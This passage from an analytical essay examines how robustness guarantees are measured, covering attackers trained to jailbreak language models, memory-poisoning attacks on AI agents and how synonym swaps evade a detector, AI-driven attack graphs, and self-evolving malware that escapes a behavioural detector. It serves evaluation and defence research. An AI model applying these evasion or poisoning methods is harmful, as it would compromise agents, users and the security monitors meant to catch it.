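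The fourth test comes closest to measuring exploitability, because the attacker can learn what it needs about a single defender that no longer changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they did not train. In conversations of up to five turns, their 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests before training and 91% afterwards. Attackers whose developers had only removed their safety training succeeded on between 12% and 55%. A test that prompts an attacker without training it on the target can therefore miss many attacks that would succeed.

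The main results for AdvGame, MAGIC, AdvGRPO and GPT-5.6 don't include this test on the jointly trained defenders. Paulus and colleagues do part of it by running search attacks on AdvGame's finished Qwen defender. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7.2% for PAIR, 10.0% for TAP and 25.3% for GCG. GCG uses the model's gradients to build strings of often unreadable text. The penalty for unreadable text had kept AdvGame's attacker from using such prompts, and Paulus and colleagues argue that a separate filter should catch them.

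The missing test for GPT-5.6 is to freeze the model, keep training GPT-Red against it alone, and report how attack success changes during training. If the success rate stayed below 4% after a long run, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than the existing figure.

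## Values projected from models and trends

Freezing GPT-5.6 and training a new attacker against it would be expensive, but OpenAI could do it. Many systems can't be tested this way. Police can't measure an airport's detection rate by asking terrorists to attack it. Researchers then often project a value, meaning they derive it from assumed payoffs or an extrapolated trend without testing best responses. Some solve a game with estimated payoffs. Others let two sides adapt to each other until attacks stop working, and call the end state an equilibrium. Still others fit a curve to past results and extend it.

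### When the assumed payoffs are wrong

In the three-attack example, the attacks earn 2, 5 and 8, and the defender flags them 0%, 30% and 60% of the time. These rates make all three equally attractive if the penalty for detection is 10. If the defender has overestimated the penalty and it is actually 8, the attacks are worth 2, 5 − 8 × 0.3 = 2.6 and 8 − 8 × 0.6 = 3.2, so every attacker chooses the third.

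The detection rate rises from the predicted 36% to 60%, but the attacker's payoff also rises, from 2 to 3.2, and the defender's falls from −5.6 to −6.8. The company might therefore mistake the higher detection rate for good news. The next table compares this error with the opposite one. Its last column gives the payoff the defender could have secured if it had known the true penalty.

| True penalty | Attack chosen | Attacks detected | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Best possible |
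|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | Only 8 | 60% | 3.2 | −6.8 | −6.5 |
| **10** | All three | 36% | 2 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| **12** | Only 2 | 0% | 2 | −5.6 | −5.0 |

An error of about a fifth in the penalty, in either direction, moves the detection rate from 36% to 60% or to zero. Even a tiny error can do this, because the equilibrium rates make the attacker exactly indifferent between attacks, and almost any error ends that indifference. At a true penalty of 9.9, for example, the richest attack is worth 2.06 and the safest is worth 2, so an attacker who notices the difference always picks the richest.

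The payoffs are much less sensitive to error. At a penalty of 9.9 the defender gets −5.66 instead of −5.6. In general, the error in a zero-sum game's value is never larger than the largest error in its payoffs. This bound doesn't apply to a projected detection rate unless the rate itself is the payoff, as it was in the detector table. The table above also shows that most of the defender's loss at a penalty of 8 comes from the penalty being smaller than it assumed, while choosing the wrong strategy lowers its payoff by only 0.3.

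### Attack graphs drawn by a language model

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) automates the estimation. An AI agent tries to break into a system, and a language model turns the agent's log into an attack graph, a map of the stages an attacker can pass through and the moves between them. A program then uses this graph to solve a zero-sum game called Cut-the-Rope, in which the attacker picks a route to a target and the defender picks a stage to inspect. For one illustrative graph, the program computes that the attacker reaches the target 3.53% of the time at equilibrium.

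That number depends on many assumptions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give each move a score in place of a probability of success. The score is based on how much of the log separates the move from the next vulnerability, measured in messages, amount of text and cost. If ten messages separate them in an 80-message log, the message part of the score is 1 − 9/79, or 0.89. The score measures how quickly one agent reached the vulnerability, not how likely another attacker is to succeed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also assume that the attacker makes two moves on average between inspections.

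The assumed speed seems to matter more than the defence. In the illustration, the defender inspects one stage 67% of the time and another 33%, and each of the attacker's two routes goes through one of these stages. If an inspection always stops an attacker whose route it covers, the reported figures imply that the attacker would succeed on an uninspected route only 5% or 11% of the time, depending on the route. The 3.53% chance of success covers a single interval between inspections. An attacker who could start again in each of 20 independent intervals would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once.

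A reported value of zero is even harder to interpret. The program returns zero, the best possible score for the defender, when the attacker has only one route, because the defender can always inspect it. It also returns zero in the worst situation for the defender, when the attacker can go straight from the entry point to a vulnerable stage and there is nothing to inspect.

The published formula and the program give different answers. The formula counts the attacker as caught only if the attacker is at the inspected stage when the defender inspects it. For example, on a route with an entry point, one stage to inspect and a target, with two moves expected per interval, the chances that the attacker is at each of the three are in the ratio 1:2:2. Under the formula, the defender catches the attacker 40% of the time, so the attacker's success rate is at least 60%. The program reports a success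 rate of zero for a graph with only this route.

The value also depends on who or what draws the graph. For one website's log, graphs from three language models gave attacker success rates between 2.6% and 3.6%, while graphs from two other models and a human expert gave zero. On the expert's graph, the reported defender always inspects one particular stage and the reported attacker always takes a route through it. Another listed route avoids that stage and reaches the same end point, so these strategies don't look like best responses on the graph as drawn. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the models found 70–90% of the experts' key stages, but the values evidently can still differ despite this overlap.

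What they did observe is how well an AI agent attacks when it receives advice based on the game. They ran 44 trials on a single practice target:

- Without advice, the agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs.
- With advice that fixed rules produced from the equilibrium, it succeeded in 3 of 15.
- With advice that a language model wrote from the equilibrium, it succeeded in 6 of 14.

If the advice made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in its favour as large as the one between the first and last results about 9% of the time. No trial tested advice that a language model wrote without seeing an equilibrium, so the improvement may come more from the language model than from the game theory.

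They also staged matches between teams of agents that attacked each other while defending themselves. The best guided team beat an unguided one by 52% to 29% in one game and by 38% to 33% in another, with the remaining matches tied. These results are some evidence that the guidance is useful, but they can't confirm the 3.53% because no experiment had a defender follow the computed inspection plan while attackers tried to get past it.

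### Malware and a detector that adapt to each other

If neither side of a contest has improved for a while, the contest may be at equilibrium, or one side may not have searched hard enough. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) describes a laboratory for studying this on isolated virtual machines. Every 90 seconds, a detector checks the machines for suspicious patterns in what programs do and when they do it, and kills any process it confirms as malicious. Whether a malware variant survives depends on what happens on the machines, whereas earlier experiments mostly scored evasion against a fixed detector in simulation.

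The detector caught the original malware 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.84%. In a separate test, four existing security systems, including Microsoft Defender, ran on the same machine as the malware and detected nothing while it stole files, made itself persistent and communicated with its operator.

A reader might take the 93% as a floor for the detector. The later rounds rule that out:

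1. When the defence relied on blacklists, it raised no alerts in 12 combinations of malware variant and defence intensity.
2. When the detector hunted by behaviour, all nine variants died.
3. An attempt to change the malware's timing backfired. Its pauses ran into a fixed 15-second limit, and these variants died fastest.
4. After Luo made two of the malware's fixed settings adjustable, one variant survived all three of its runs, finished its tasks and escaped detection in six patrol rounds.

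Six independent patrol rounds without a detection are compatible with any detection rate up to about 39% per round. The 93% comes from a single attack, so it is only an upper limit on the detector's guarantee.

Luo analyzed the detector and predicted that malware could escape by changing its timing and no longer hiding its files. The surviving variant did both. This is a better test of a projection than most in this field, because the experiment could have contradicted it. But the search wasn't entirely independent of the prediction, since the variant appeared only after Luo widened the range of settings the search could explore.

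These four rounds don't reach an equilibrium, because the defender has not yet responded to the attacker's latest improvement.

Luo also uses "equilibrium" to describe the situation outside the laboratory, where nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding at scale. Luo argues that this equilibrium favours a defender who concentrates on stopping malware from spreading. The lack of observed success is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be right. Luo notes that people still run the most sophisticated intrusions. If their methods work well enough, attackers have little reason to invest in self-evolving malware, even if it would work.

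### Zero success against three attacks

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies AI agents that store notes from past conversations and retrieve the ones most similar to a new query. An attacker who gets a malicious note into this memory can influence the agent in later sessions. The defender moves first by choosing a detection rule, and the attacker responds to it.

Gowda's main detector rejects notes that resemble past queries too closely, because a malicious note has to resemble users' queries for the agent to retrieve it. Gowda proves, for a simple version of the detector, that if an attacker could change a note's numerical representation in small continuous steps, any step that lowered the detector's score would also make retrieval less likely.

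The full defence rejects a note if any of three checks flags it. The first is the similarity detector, the second compares the note with 16 test queries, and the third flags notes that lack a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the defender adds to legitimate notes. The table gives the share of malicious notes that each check caught in three published attacks.

| Attack | Watermark | Similarity detector | Test queries | Combined |
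|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentPoison** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **MINJA** | 100% | 40% | 7% | 100% |
| **InjecMEM** | 100% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The combined defence reduced the attackers' success to zero. Gowda describes this as "the defender's ideal equilibrium where the adversary's best response yields zero utility". But the experiment tested three attacks, with 5, 10 and 15 malicious notes respectively. Other researchers had designed these attacks before the defence existed, so the experiment didn't test a best response to it.

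The 100% detection rate for MINJA depends on the watermark. MINJA gets the agent itself to store the malicious note, and Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails silently when automatic storage bypasses the defender's control. Without the watermark, the other two checks would catch at most 40% + 7% = 47% of MINJA's notes. An appendix attributes the perfect result on MINJA to the similarity detector, which is hard to reconcile with that detector's 40% in the table. The combined defence's reported false alarm rate is also zero, but it can't be lower than the 1% rate for the test queries alone.

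Gowda tested an adaptive attacker against the similarity detector alone. The attacker knew the detector's settings and replaced four or five words in each note with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the notes evaded the detector, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because swapping a word is a discrete jump, not a small continuous step. The size of the effect is uncertain, since in another of Gowda's tables the detector catches 80% of the reworded MINJA notes. Gowda reports no result for the synonym attack against the combined defence, so nobody can say whether the value is near zero.

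Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't settle this either, because the proof doesn't give the equilibrium's value. Gowda's proof covers a single detector with an adjustable threshold, and it has a gap. It shows that the attacker's success rate can jump up at a limit but not down, which guarantees a threshold where that rate is highest, but the defender needs one where it is lowest. The malware detector with scores between 0 and 1 had no best threshold for the same reason. The defender can still get as close as it likes to the best result, so the gap matters less than the untested attack.

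The same experiments show that a weak test can easily make an agent look more robust than it is. AgentPoison plants malicious notes for the agent to retrieve when a query contains a trigger phrase. The agent retrieved these notes for 25% of test queries when the phrase was left out. When the queries included the phrase, as the attack's designers had specified, the agent retrieved malicious notes for all of them.

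### Extending a trend

Researchers who extrapolate robustness usually fit a formula in which the error falls as a power of the computation C, possibly towards a floor a:

$$\text{robust error} = a + b\,C^{-k}$$

People often want to know the floor most, but it may be hard to estimate from the data. Suppose a developer trains three models, each with ten times as much computation as the last, and measures robust errors of 50%, 40% and 32%. A curve with no floor, in which each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the error, fits exactly. A curve with a floor of 10%, in which each increase removes a quarter of the error above the floor, gives 50%, 40% and 32.5%. On 10,000 test images the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the developer can't tell from these measurements which curve is right. With enough computation, robust accuracy would approach 100% under the first curve but only 90% under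 the second.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They varied model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images on CIFAR-10. Their laws predicted that robust accuracy under AutoAttack would rise slowly and level off near 90%. They also used the laws to choose a more efficient combination of model and data, which beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. This result is a useful check on the laws close to the range where they were fitted. It is much weaker evidence for a plateau near 90%, because their best model reached about 74%.

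A small study with human volunteers gives a separate reason to expect a limit. People also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like their original class. The limit may therefore come partly from the scoring, which counts the original label as correct whatever the altered image looks like. It is not a proven limit on classifiers, since the transport bounds allow perfect accuracy on the training images at this budget. The laws also describe accuracy only under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack would change the data points and could change the fitted curve.

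*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) scaled up both attacker and defender, testing several families of language models on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Adversarial training helped, but in every model tested the attacker gained more from extra computation than the defender did. The paper suggests that larger adversarially trained models might give the defender the advantage in the long run.

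The measured results behind that conclusion favour the attacker, and only the projection favours the defender. The projection also assumes that attacks will keep improving at the same rate as the methods in the study. A new kind of attack can shift the whole curve, as the search attack did when it raised the success rate against one defence from 2% to 96%.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a trend that looks better for the defender. Zaremba and colleagues let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more compute before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as compute increased, without any adversarial training. They reported important exceptions and looked for new attacks aimed at the models' reasoning.

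In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) then questioned an assumption behind this trend, that attackers can't see the model's reasoning. They found the same improvement in smaller open models when the reasoning was hidden, but when attackers could see it, more reasoning made the models less robust. A curve fitted under only one of these conditions could not have revealed this reversal.

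### Patrols and human attackers

Security games for patrols have been used longer than any of these systems, but their equilibrium values are hard to check. Attacks on airports and flights are so rare that years without one would be likely even under a bad patrol plan. Researchers have therefore studied people playing attackers in experiments, and crimes common enough to measure.

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) had 547 people play more than 11,000 games in total. Participants chose a target after seeing how well the defender covered each one, and they often didn't choose the one with the highest expected payoff. A defence designed around a model of how people choose did better than one that assumed perfect rationality. Security experts played more rationally than online workers, but the defence based on the model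 still did better against the experts.

Such models usually assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In a quantal response, the probability of choosing an option with payoff U is proportional to

$$e^{\lambda U}$$

where λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches a best response.

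In the three-attack example, every attack is worth 2 at equilibrium, so an attacker who follows this rule uses each one a third of the time. The detection rate is then 30% instead of 36%, but the defender still gets its guaranteed payoff of −5.6.

When the game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum one, the same kind of attacker can make a projection badly wrong. In the speeding example, where an uncaught speeder gains 1 and a caught one loses 4, suppose the police commit to patrolling 21% of the time. Speeding is then worth 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 and obeying is worth 0. If drivers respond optimally, none of them speed, so the projection is perfect deterrence. With λ = 1, about 49% of drivers speed, because a difference of 0.05 is too small to influence them much. Even at 40% patrolling, 27% would speed.

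Poaching happens often enough that PAWS, a system for planning ranger patrols, can use past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami et al., 2020) describes field tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers patrolled areas with different predicted levels of risk, and their findings supported the predictions.

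That is good evidence for the model of where poachers go. But to measure the equilibrium value of the patrol game, we would also need to know how many snares the rangers missed and how poachers responded when the patrols changed. Patrol records are a poor guide to both, because rangers can find snares only where they look.

### How to test a projection

The easiest way to test a game with estimated payoffs is to compare attackers' actual choices with the predicted ones. In the three-attack equilibrium, attackers use the three attacks 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. A company that sees only the most lucrative attack knows that something is wrong, even though its detection rate has gone up. It should measure the penalty again, for example by checking how quickly banned attackers return, and publish the detection rate for the whole plausible range of penalties.

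To test the 3.53% from the attack graph, researchers would have to build the illustrated system, let a defender follow the computed inspection plan, and let attackers use any route they can find, including routes missing from the graph. About 330 independent trials would measure a rate near 3.5% to within two percentage points. Researchers would also need to define success over a fixed period, since the computed figure covers only one interval between inspections.

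Once a contest stops changing, each side needs a new opponent. Luo could retrain the detector against the surviving variant, freeze it, and search again for malware that escapes it. Gowda could run the synonym attack against all three checks at once, with MINJA's notes entering through automatic storage as they would in practice. If these attackers fail after a long search, the results would support an estimate of the guarantee. Estimating the value would also require a corresponding search for a better defence.

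A trend becomes testable when researchers publish the forecast before they train the next model. They can fit the curve to the smaller models, predict a range for the largest, and then attack that model with methods designed for it. Repeating the strongest attack on the smaller models would show whether the slope holds or was a result of weaker attacks.

Testing a patrol plan requires a comparison group. Rangers could assign similar areas at random to the computed plan or to their usual one, and send separate teams to search both groups of areas thoroughly for snares. For airports, the closest substitute is a team of testers who choose their own methods and try to get past the patrols. Their success rate would measure the patrols against those testers, and better-prepared attackers could succeed more often.
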